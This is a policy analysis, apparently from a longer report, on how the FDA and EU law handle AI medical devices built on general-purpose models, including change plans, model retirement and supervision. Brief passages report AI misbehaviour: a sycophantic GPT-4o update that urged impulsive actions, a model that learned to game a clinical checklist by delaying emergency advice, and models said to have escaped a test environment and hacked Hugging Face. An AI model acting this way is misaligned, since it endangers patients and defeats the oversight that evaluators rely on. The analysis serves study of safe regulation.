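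Individual reports also would not reveal that a tool's probabilities are badly wrong. A tool that tells one healthy patient there is an 80% chance of disease may be working perfectly, but it is badly wrong if it tells 100 patients the same and only 30 have the disease. Doctors may also stop using a tool they find unhelpful, and nobody has to report that.

Outside researchers found such problems in a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals used the tool, although the FDA had not reviewed it. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that the researchers compared its alerts with patients' records and found that it had missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

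Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use a device, and check whether it treats similar patients alike. This would help with changes the maker knows about, but a maker may never hear that a hospital has bought a new scanner, and the hospital usually holds the diagnoses needed to measure accuracy. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, complain that current rules give too little direction on how to detect or respond to drift in a device's performance. In surgery, where a wrong cut is irreversible, waiting for enough cases to prove a decline in accuracy could be especially harmful.

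### An attempt to review companies instead

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA used its Software Precertification Pilot Program to explore whether it could rely less on reviewing each product and more on judging the company behind it. More than 100 companies showed interest, and the agency chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

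The FDA would first appraise how a company developed, tested and maintained its software. The appraisal would cover product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether the company looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that passed could sell some lower-risk software without a review and get a shorter review for the rest. In return, it would collect data on how its products performed in real use, which was meant to make up for the lighter review before sale.

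The pilot had to work within existing law, which requires the FDA to judge the device, so a company's good record cannot replace the evidence required for a product. The FDA therefore tested the approach on De Novo applications, which limited the number and range of products it could include. It also could not reserve the easier route for companies it had appraised, because any later maker can use a De Novo category.

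In its final report on the precertification pilot, in September 2022, the FDA concluded that precertification would need new legislation. Three months later Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, but not precertification. The pilot showed that a US regulator whose powers cover products can't switch to overseeing companies on its own. It didn't show whether good companies reliably make good medical software, and its nine participants would have been poor evidence of how ordinary developers behave, because they were volunteers and several were among the world's largest technology and health companies.

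### Staff, review times and monitoring

The FDA has to manage the growing number of devices with a smaller workforce. In March 2025, the US health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 full-time jobs. The department promised to spare device reviewers and inspectors, although a month earlier the FDA had dismissed some device staff and then asked many of them to return. The department gave no figure for job losses among digital health specialists, so the effect on AI oversight is hard to measure.

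Reviews do not seem to have slowed down. Innolitics put the median time to clear an AI device in 2025 at 142 days and the average at 150, both slightly shorter than the year before despite a government shutdown. Authorisations rose by 43% that year, by Alshahrani's count. These figures show that the agency kept up with applications, but not how thoroughly it examined them or whether it had any staff left to study devices already on sale.

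Monitoring after sale has moved much more slowly. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and took comments until December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress separately told the agency to report, within 90 days of its 2026 budget becoming law, whether it needed new powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already advised the FDA in 2024 to identify the legal changes it needed and tell Congress.

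The request for comments has not yet led to binding rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities for 2026, but describes them as still to come. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which was open for comment until 19 October, sets out several possible ways to monitor generative AI devices according to their risk. Neither consultation requires makers to check whether a device already in hospitals is still as accurate as it was when the FDA cleared it.

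## Can a change plan work for a general-purpose model?

A predetermined change control plan suits a product like Fibresolve. Its maker owned the model, made a change listed in the plan and, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model has much less control, and the model's supplier has no single product to plan for.

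### Four conditions for a workable plan

No law sets out what makes these plans work, but the FDA's guidance seems to take four things for granted:

- a fixed intended use;
- a result that testers can measure against a reference answer;
- changes that the maker can list in advance;
- a maker who controls when and how the product changes.

A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee, developers don't typically create such models for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. The triage company can declare a purpose for its assistant, but the underlying model can still perform other tasks. A nurse might ask it about a drug dose and get a fluent answer. The FDA warned that this flexibility can make it hard to confirm the limits of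 a device's intended use.

The company can use filters and instructions to limit what the assistant does, and the FDA is considering how to test those limits. Innolitics reports that the benchmarks in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper would include attempts to manipulate a device into acting outside its scope. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. The assistant can therefore come close to having a fixed use, even though the underlying model remains general-purpose.

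Reference answers are harder to establish. Fibresolve gives one of two results, which can be checked against the diagnosis doctors eventually reach, but Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task to test. The triage assistant is in between, because its urgency level has a fairly clear right answer but its written advice doesn't.

For open-ended medical text, clinicians' judgement is usually the best reference, but clinicians often disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful.

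Using a second model as a judge makes testing cheaper but can miss the most important errors. In another evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. This would be a serious weakness in triage, where omitted advice such as "go to hospital if the pain returns" may be the most important part of the answer.

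The FDA has suggested comparing generative devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. A company could measure its device against either, but it would still have to choose a pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, complains that the discussion paper doesn't explain how makers should set the design requirements that determine pass marks.

The supplier of a general-purpose model can't list its changes in the way the FDA expects. It can announce more training, but it often can't predict what the training will do, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The triage company could list "replace the underlying model" in its plan, but that one entry could cover thousands of changes in behaviour. The FDA did let Fibresolve's maker plan a new model architecture, so even a major change can be specific enough for a plan, but that company built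 and trained the replacement itself.

The last condition, control, fails most clearly. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper distinguishes changes the device maker starts from those that come from a model's continuing evolution or an outside developer. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, whereas a generative device may drift without any distinct change. A company that hasn't changed its own code may not realise it has anything to test.

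### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the triage assistant has an approved plan that covers better detection of emergencies and a new format for patient records. The supplier then announces that it will retire the underlying model and offers a successor. The plan doesn't list a switch to a new model, so the ordinary rules apply, and the company will probably need to submit a new application.

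A better plan would have listed the replacement of the model, with tests for the whole assistant. Even then, the company could run into trouble if the supplier had already switched off the old model. The FDA wants makers to compare a new version with both the original and the version it replaces. The FDA also treats it as a deviation when a maker doesn't or can't follow its plan. With the old model gone, the company couldn't run it on new cases. It could save the old model's answers to a fixed set of cases, but those answers would be useless for any patient added later.

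The FDA hasn't decided how to treat such replacements. Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from a note in the maker's own files to FDA permission before each change, with change plans as one possibility. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington notes that the FDA authorised its first change plans as early as 2020, before Congress had legislated or the agency had issued guidance on them. The FDA may again decide individual cases before it sets a general policy. Until there is a policy, the triage company has four main options, which it can combine.

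The company can keep its assistant on a fixed version of the underlying model. Suppliers commonly give versions dated names that a customer can specify, which is called pinning. This keeps the assistant close to the product that the FDA examined, but it also means missing improvements and repairs. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control, warns that cloud models may still change without notice even though their providers number the versions. It recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision, so that an operator can at least trace which version was responsible.

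A pinned version also lasts only as long as the supplier keeps it running. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5, a preview version, from its programming interface that July. At the FDA's median clearance time of 142 days, a company that applied on the first day of a 60-day notice period would have no authorised product for 82 days. The gap would be longer in practice, because the company would need to test the new model before applying.

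Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That doesn't give customers continued access, but an old version could technically be run again for a regulatory comparison. Regulators could reasonably ask suppliers to medical companies to offer this.

The second option is to retest the assistant on a locked set of cases, which the developers never see. Suppose the company wants to rule out a drop of more than 3 percentage points in the share of emergencies the assistant recognises. If the old and new versions are equally good but disagree on 8% of emergencies, the company needs about 700 emergency cases for an 80% chance of passing. Collecting and labelling these cases is expensive, but the company can reuse some of them.

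The overall score can still hide a dangerous change. If 5% of the emergencies are strokes, the set contains only 35 of them. A new model that missed 20% of strokes instead of 10% would miss about seven instead of three or four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The total share of emergencies recognised would fall by just half a point, well within the margin. The company would need separate, larger samples for the conditions where mistakes do the most harm.

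Repeated use would weaken the locked test set, as it would Fibresolve's. The FDA also wants test data that wasn't used to train the model, but the triage company rents its model and can't inspect the supplier's training data. Published cases are especially risky, because the supplier may have collected them from the internet.

The nightly tests that Innolitics proposed would quickly reveal a large drop in performance on the chosen cases, even after an unannounced change. They would do little to detect problems with rare conditions or with questions nobody had included. "Shadow deployment", another method in the FDA's paper, tests the new version on current patients by running it alongside the old one without showing staff the new version's answers. A department with 200 patients a day would see 12,000 in 60 days. If one in twenty had an emergency, that would give 600 emergency cases, fewer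 than the 700 in the example, and some final diagnoses would arrive too late. Several hospitals together could collect enough cases in time, provided the supplier kept both versions available.

The third option is a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to these updates. Notice gives the company time, but the company still won't know what will change in a triage conversation. A small medical company may also lack the bargaining power to get more than the supplier's standard terms. The most useful clause would guarantee that the old and new versions both run long enough for testing and, if necessary, an FDA review.

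Finally, the company can switch to another supplier. This ends its dependence on the old supplier but replaces the whole model at once, so the new model needs at least as much testing as the old supplier's successor model would. Instructions that worked with one model may work badly with another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a prompt designed to reduce unsafe overconfidence also reduced correct diagnoses, by 2 points in one model and 58 in another. The company could avoid forced retirement by running its own copy of an open-weight model, but it would take on the same hardware and maintenance burden as under Engler's proposal and possibly have a less capable model.

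For a product used in emergencies, a pinned version with a guaranteed overlap period looks like the best basic arrangement. Keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready would add protection against a sudden withdrawal but would nearly double the testing.

### Updates with unexpected effects

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a change can pass a developer's tests and still go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

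On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Because of this kind of risk, the FDA asks device makers to assess the combined effect of planned changes.

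OpenAI had run four broad kinds of checks before release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | These focused mainly on harm by malicious users |

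OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. The measurements looked good, but some experts felt vaguely uneasy. The company went with the measurements and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems block future releases, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

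A change plan might not have stopped this update, because its pass marks cover only what the maker thought to measure. A sycophantic triage assistant might do well on written case summaries but still agree with a frightened patient who insists that their chest pain is only indigestion. The FDA's proposed benchmarks include resistance to giving too much reassurance, so a company that used them would be more likely to notice the problem.

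The case also applies less directly to regulated products, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT, and a company using a pinned version of GPT-4o would probably have avoided the update. But it weakens the argument for relying on notice, since a supplier can't warn its customers about an effect it hasn't noticed. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it prominently, and it admitted that its release notes hadn't included enough information.

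Medical studies have found similar surprises, though most don't compare successive commercial versions of one model on patient outcomes. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou's 2025 study, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, examined several generations of models and found that the share of language models' medical answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A test of medical accuracy alone wouldn't have detected that change. The change may not have made patients less safe, since people may ignore disclaimers, but a hospital would want to know that its assistant had stopped giving them.

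Training a model to score well on a medical test can make its advice worse. In a study of clinical consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, developers rewarded a model for each item on a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling the emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. Measured against separate criteria from physicians, its advice was less appropriate than before this training. The study didn't measure harm to patients, but it is good evidence that the score used to improve an update shouldn't also be the main evidence that the update is safe.

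### Safety frameworks as change plans

The supplier could have its own change plan for the model. The nearest existing examples are the safety frameworks in which developers promise to test for dangerous abilities and set out how they will respond.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last fully assessed one, defined as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Measuring from the last assessed model instead of the last release stops a developer from avoiding the test through a series of small updates. The rule in medicine that compares each update with the original device works similarly.

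The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and smaller updates with an unexpectedly significant rise in capability. That wording leaves a gap, since OpenAI needs some testing to find out whether a rise was unexpected. The GPT-4o update shows another gap, because OpenAI tests potentially frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model can become harmfully flattering without getting better at either.

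These frameworks have some of the same parts as a medical change plan, but they differ in who has authority:

| | Medical change plan | Developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | Each change on the list | A set rise in capability, a new model or the passage of time |
| What is fixed in advance | Changes, test methods and pass marks | Levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards they require |
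| What the test must show | The product is still safe and effective | The model is below a dangerous level, or its safeguards are good enough |
| Who approves the plan | The FDA | The developer |
| Who decides on an update | The maker, using the approved tests | The developer's leadership |
| What happens after a failure | The maker may not release the update | The developer adds safeguards, limits the release or delays it |
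| Who can change the plan | The maker, normally with FDA permission | The developer |

The tests also differ in that medical ones are usually meant to detect whether a new version has become much worse, while tests for dangerous abilities are meant to detect whether it has become much better. A developer could release a less accurate model without adding to the risk of cyberattacks, but an excellent model might need stronger safeguards or be too dangerous to release. Tests for dangerous abilities therefore have no direct equivalent of the non-inferiority margin, though a developer can set a ceiling on capability and test whether the model has reached it.

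The most important difference is that AI developers' frameworks lack outside approval. A device maker can't lower an approved pass mark because a competitor has done so. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ARI's complaint about weakened safety promises concerns the same problem. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to update their model reports after certain changes, so someone outside the company reads them, but developers still set their own risk tiers.

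A real change plan for a model would need a regulator to approve the developer's thresholds, tests and responses before an update. It could cover the few dangers that are much the same in every use. It could also require suppliers to keep old versions available for comparison and to run customers' sealed cases on a new model before release. It couldn't contain pass marks for triage, lending and every other use, because neither the supplier nor an AI regulator would know them all.

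### Would an FDA for AI work?

Some researchers would go further and require government approval before a developer could release, or even train, a frontier model (one of the most advanced). In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and needs a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

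One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose, but a model can gain tools, new instructions and further training after approval, and a licence would have to specify which of these changes made it a different product. The FDA avoids much of this problem with generative devices by evaluating the finished product as people will use it. A regulator of models couldn't do this because it would have to act before most of the products built on them existed.

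Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms of frontier AI. People may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are, whereas a drug trial can test for a known outcome, such as death within five years, and estimate its probability. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA sees a version of this problem even in medical devices, because generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. But at least some dangerous abilities can be tested with a clear experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, measured whether models could break into a hardened network.

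Their remaining objections are that risks may spread and that many companies and people contribute to an AI system. A drug trial mostly endangers its participants, who have consented. But when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the experiment harmed outsiders. An approval system that begins at release would come too late to prevent such harm. It would also miss a fine-tuner who removes a model's safeguards after approval.

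More optimistic proposals try to solve these problems by starting oversight earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of planned training runs. Regulators could later require a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually approve some runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches and certain biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional in the US and could give agencies enough flexibility to keep up. It draws on aviation, where regulators approve an aircraft's design and components, and separately approve the manufacture of copies.

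Approval before training would work better for checking security than for checking capability. Before the run begins, a regulator can inspect a company's defences against theft and how its test environment is built. But it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and forecasts of what the model will be able to do may be wrong. Anyone predicting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score from its training plan would probably have been wrong. The comparison with aviation has a similar weakness, because certified aircraft don't usually gain new abilities through further training.

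The FDA's system has other parts worth copying besides approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the agency's power to correct problems as strong, because the FDA can order recalls and changes, but finds its monitoring after sale weaker than its review before sale. Correction can be faster for a hosted model than for a device, as OpenAI's one-day rollback showed. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so the case for requiring approval before its release is much stronger.

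Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation permanently. They expect experience with other AI rules and better testing methods to overcome some of the problems. Their position seems more realistic than adopting the FDA model whole or rejecting it, especially since tests for specific dangers have improved faster than tests for general safety.

### Which parts carry over

The methods of a change plan transfer well to a product built on a general-purpose model. The triage company can set pass marks before it tests a new model, compare it with the old one on sealed cases, look for combined effects and prepare to reverse the change. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend much the same steps for clinical AI, with assessors who don't know which version produced each answer. They add that a company should reverse an update if clinical performance falls short, even if automated scores have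 improved.

The maker's permission to proceed without a new FDA review is harder to transfer to a general-purpose model. That permission is reasonable when the new model does the same narrow job, the tests cover the dangerous mistakes and the old version stays available during the switch. Without that overlap, the maker may have to choose between an untested model and no product. For an assistant that gives open-ended advice, the tests are probably too weak to justify the same freedom, and the FDA should see the results before patients depend on the new version.

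A regulator could approve thresholds for a few severe dangers from the model itself and require new tests when its capability rises. But it couldn't assume that every product built on the model would stay safe just because the supplier kept to a fixed list of approved changes. The supplier's plan can limit how much the model could help an attacker, but only the triage company's own tests can show whether the next version still recognises a stroke.

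## How has the European Union divided the work between the two?

In the EU, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the products that companies build with them. EU institutions argued for months over whether the AI requirements for medical devices, machinery and similar goods should be in the AI Act or in each product's own law. They settled the question, at least for now, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The AI requirements for machinery makers will be in machinery law, while makers of medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law.

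### Two lists of product laws

An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk under the AI Act if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections.

Section A now contains eleven laws, on products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products, alongside the product law. Section B contains nine laws, on aircraft, cars, trains, ship equipment and, since July, machinery. For high-risk AI in these products, the Commission has to bring the Act's requirements into each product's own rules, because hardly any of the Act applies directly.

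The July regulation also clarifies what a safety component is. In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway would count, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that predicts busy periods to shorten waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger somebody. Without that exception, makers could avoid the high-risk duties by describing a dangerous function as a convenience, since they declare the software's purpose themselves.

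The triage assistant doesn't need this test because the software is itself the medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that only the narrow group of devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category. EU device law rarely allows self-certification for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

### Machinery moved to its own law

The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for moving machinery to Section B. One is the possible overlap between the AI Act and machinery law. The other is the need to simplify the rules in view of the "specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", which the preamble doesn't explain.

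The move keeps the requirements, which the Commission must write into machinery law through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. They must also cover four duties of the provider: quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

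Aviation, which was already in Section B, shows how much looser the arrangement can be.

| | Medical devices (Section A) | Machinery (Section B) | Aviation (Section B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where makers find the AI requirements | In the AI Act | In machinery law, once the Commission adds them | In aviation rules, as the Commission writes them |
| How closely the requirements follow the AI Act | Fully, except where the Commission limits a duty | They must reflect it and protect people to a consistent level | The Commission must take it into account |
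| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | No fixed date |

The machinery list leaves out one duty that matters for products built on general-purpose models. Suppose a company builds a warehouse robot that uses a supplier's model to interpret spoken instructions and decide where to move. Under Section A, the supplier would have to agree in writing what information and technical access the robot maker gets, and the July regulation added fines for breaking this duty. But the duty doesn't apply to high-risk AI under Section B, and the Commission isn't required to put an equivalent into machinery law. The robot maker would still receive the basic documentation that every model provider owes to companies downstream, because that duty applies to the model, but it would have to negotiate for anything more.

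Timing is another weakness. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the new machinery rules, which they can extend by two more. If the Commission waited until early June 2028 to adopt the rules, makers might have only two months between the final text and the deadline. The regulation also has no fallback if the Commission is late. Machinery law would still cover some AI, because from January 2027 it requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, but it would cover much less than the AI Act would have.

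Machinery makers also still depend on the AI Act's technical standards. Until machinery law has its own standards for AI, a maker that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, has claimed that machinery makers would save €600,000. It has an interest in a high figure because its members include companies that would otherwise pay to comply. Any saving depends on rules the Commission has not yet written. If the Commission copies most of the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, makers will avoid some duplicate paperwork but will still have to test their data, keep logs and monitor their machines.

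### Medical devices stayed under both laws

The company that sells the triage assistant must satisfy two laws but normally needs only one assessment. The notified body that examines the assistant under device law also checks the AI Act's requirements. The company can combine its risk management work for the two laws, do the same for quality management, and keep one set of technical documents. Two EU advisory groups, one on AI and one on medical devices, encouraged this in joint guidance in 2025. The Commission must publish further guidelines on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027.

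The AI Act had already removed one overlap, in incident reporting. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so if a fault in the assistant kills a patient, the company reports the death under device law.

A shortage of qualified assessors may cause more trouble than duplicate forms. Existing notified bodies for devices may assess AI Act requirements if national authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble says this arrangement lasts 18 months, so it seems to end about six months before the product duties begin. A notified body can save time by making one application under both laws, but only where the product law provides for it.

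The designation will also specify which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. The regulation has separate codes for systems that process images, systems that process text, systems that learn from their environment, and generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models. A body that has spent years checking X-ray software may therefore need another code before it can assess the triage assistant. This precaution is sensible because the tests are so different, but it could leave few assessors for products like the assistant when demand begins.

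### How the Commission can limit duplicate duties

Article 2(13), a new provision of the AI Act, lets the Commission limit a duty where a product law in Section A already protects people equally well. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027 and specify which systems they cover, which duties they limit and on what conditions. The limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection.

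For the triage assistant, quality management is a likely candidate, because device law already requires makers to control how they design, test and correct their products. The AI Act's data rules are a less likely candidate, because they require the provider to examine training and test data for bias, which general device requirements on safety and clinical evidence address less directly. The Commission would have to compare the two laws duty by duty, which is slow but forces it to identify what would be lost.

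The product law must offer equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". Because the text says "or", a company could argue that equal protection of health is enough, even if device law protects less well against discrimination. The separate condition on the overall level of protection probably rules out that reading, but using "and" would have avoided the doubt.

The power covers the duties of providers, importers, distributors and companies that supply components such as models, but not the hospital's duties as a deployer or the provider's duty to monitor the system after sale. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act and can extend this to six. An act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028, which would give device makers about six months to adjust before the duties start. The Commission's guidelines on overlaps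 are due one day before these acts, so preparing them together would be wise.

Under Article 2(13), a medical device maker keeps each duty until the Commission has established that device law provides the same protection. But the EU removed machinery makers' direct duties in July 2026, before those duties had started to apply, and the Commission still has to write replacements. The approach for devices is safer if the Commission is late, because the duties still apply.

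### The argument over medical devices

The Commission's original proposal for the July regulation kept medical devices under both laws and only delayed the duties. Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical technology fully into the sector's own law, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. The Council, which represents national governments, insisted on duties under both laws and prevailed.

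MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published in April 2026, defended Parliament's plan. It argued that the plan would keep every safeguard, including human oversight, transparency, data governance and logging, and that the notified bodies that already specialise in medical devices would check them within the existing device assessment. The group's members would have saved money under this plan, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Two sets of requirements can produce conflicting interpretations even when one body checks both, and small companies feel the cost most. About 90% of businesses in Europe's medical technology industry are small or medium-sized, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the European Union.

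The same specialised notified bodies carry out the assessment under Section A, so their specialisation is a weaker argument for moving devices to Section B than it seems. The move would mainly change which law contains the requirements and who can alter them.

Health Action International, a health advocacy group, opposed the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it. It also rejected the proposed remedy, to "mirror" the AI Act's requirements in device law.

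The seriousness of this gap would depend on how the instruction is worded. An instruction like the one for machinery, which sets a date and a required level of protection, could preserve most of the safeguards, while an instruction only to take the AI Act into account, as in aviation, could preserve very few. Even if a sectoral law copies the safeguards well, the two laws can diverge when legislators amend one and forget to update the other.

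The July regulation contains arguments for both sides. Recital 5 (recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble) accepts that product law may sometimes protect people at least as well as the AI Act. Recital 37 defends the Act's requirements on the grounds that they address risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and concludes that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. Yet recital 42 cites possible overlaps between the Act and product law to justify moving machinery.

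These statements are consistent if the overlap is worse in machinery than in medicine, but the regulation contains no evidence that it is. Medical device law may be the better candidate for a sector-only approach, because it requires clinical evidence and has experienced assessors. But experience in the US supports recital 37. Most of the clinical studies that Windecker and colleagues examined did not report results by sex or age. The US system differs from the EU's, but this suggests that a device regulator doesn't automatically obtain good evidence about how AI performs for different groups.

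Machinery makers got their own regime, while medical device makers got a delay and a promise of limits on duplicate duties. The negotiations probably explain this difference better than the preamble does. Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission failed on 28 April. They reached a provisional deal on 6 May according to MedTech Europe, or 7 May according to Taylor Wessing. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.

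### A second attempt to move medical devices

The outcome for medical devices may not last. On 16 December 2025, about a month after proposing to keep devices under both laws, the Commission published a separate reform of device law that would move them to Section B. Medical Device Network called their removal from the AI Act's high-risk scope a fundamental shift. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) explains that an evaluation of the existing device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

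This reform isn't law. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent checks, so it too has an interest in the result.

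Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. The committee has voted, but as of 5 December the full Parliament had not endorsed its position. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. The Council's negotiators insisted on parallel duties only seven months ago, so the committee's vote is a poor guide to the final outcome.

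In the meantime, everyone must prepare for two possible laws. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties to limit for medical devices, although Article 2(13) would no longer apply to them if they moved to Section B. Notified bodies must decide whether to seek a designation they may not need. The triage company can reduce its risk by doing the work that both laws would probably require, such as testing for bias and planning human oversight, and postponing paperwork that only one requires.

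### Who supervises the finished system?

The choice between Sections A and B determines which requirements apply, while Article 75(1) determines who enforces the AI Act against a particular system. Under the July regulation, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. A developer therefore can't change its supervisor by setting up a subsidiary to build the product.

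The AI Office's sole power has exceptions for:

- systems related to products under Annex I, in either section;
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, even if another company developed the model. It supervises a deployer only when that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

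The three products in the running example have different supervisors, and for two of them, the supervisor depends on who built the product.

| | Built by the model's developer | Built by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Medical device authority | Medical device authority |
| Loan desk tool | AI Office for the developer; financial supervisor for the bank that uses it | Financial supervisor |
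| Consumer chatbot | AI Office | National AI Act authority, unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform |

A hospital that finds a fault in the triage assistant can turn to the same kind of authority whoever built it. That authority can examine the assistant against both device law and the AI Act, but neither law lets it order changes to the underlying model. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Under the AI Act, the Office then has 30 days to supply what the Office considers relevant.

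Article 75(1) is less convincing when applied to the loan desk tool. The exception for finance covers systems that financial institutions provide, and the model's developer is not a financial institution. If the developer sells the tool to a bank, the AI Office checks whether the developer has met its duties, while the financial supervisor checks how the bank uses the tool. If the bank builds an identical tool on the same model, the financial supervisor checks both. The tool affects loan applicants in the same way in each case, so the difference in oversight is hard to justify by risk.

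The two authorities can cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. That is a long time if a tool is wrongly refusing loans every day. The financial supervisor could act sooner against the bank, for example by requiring it to stop using the tool. But the developer could keep selling the tool to banks in other countries until the Office or another supervisor intervened.

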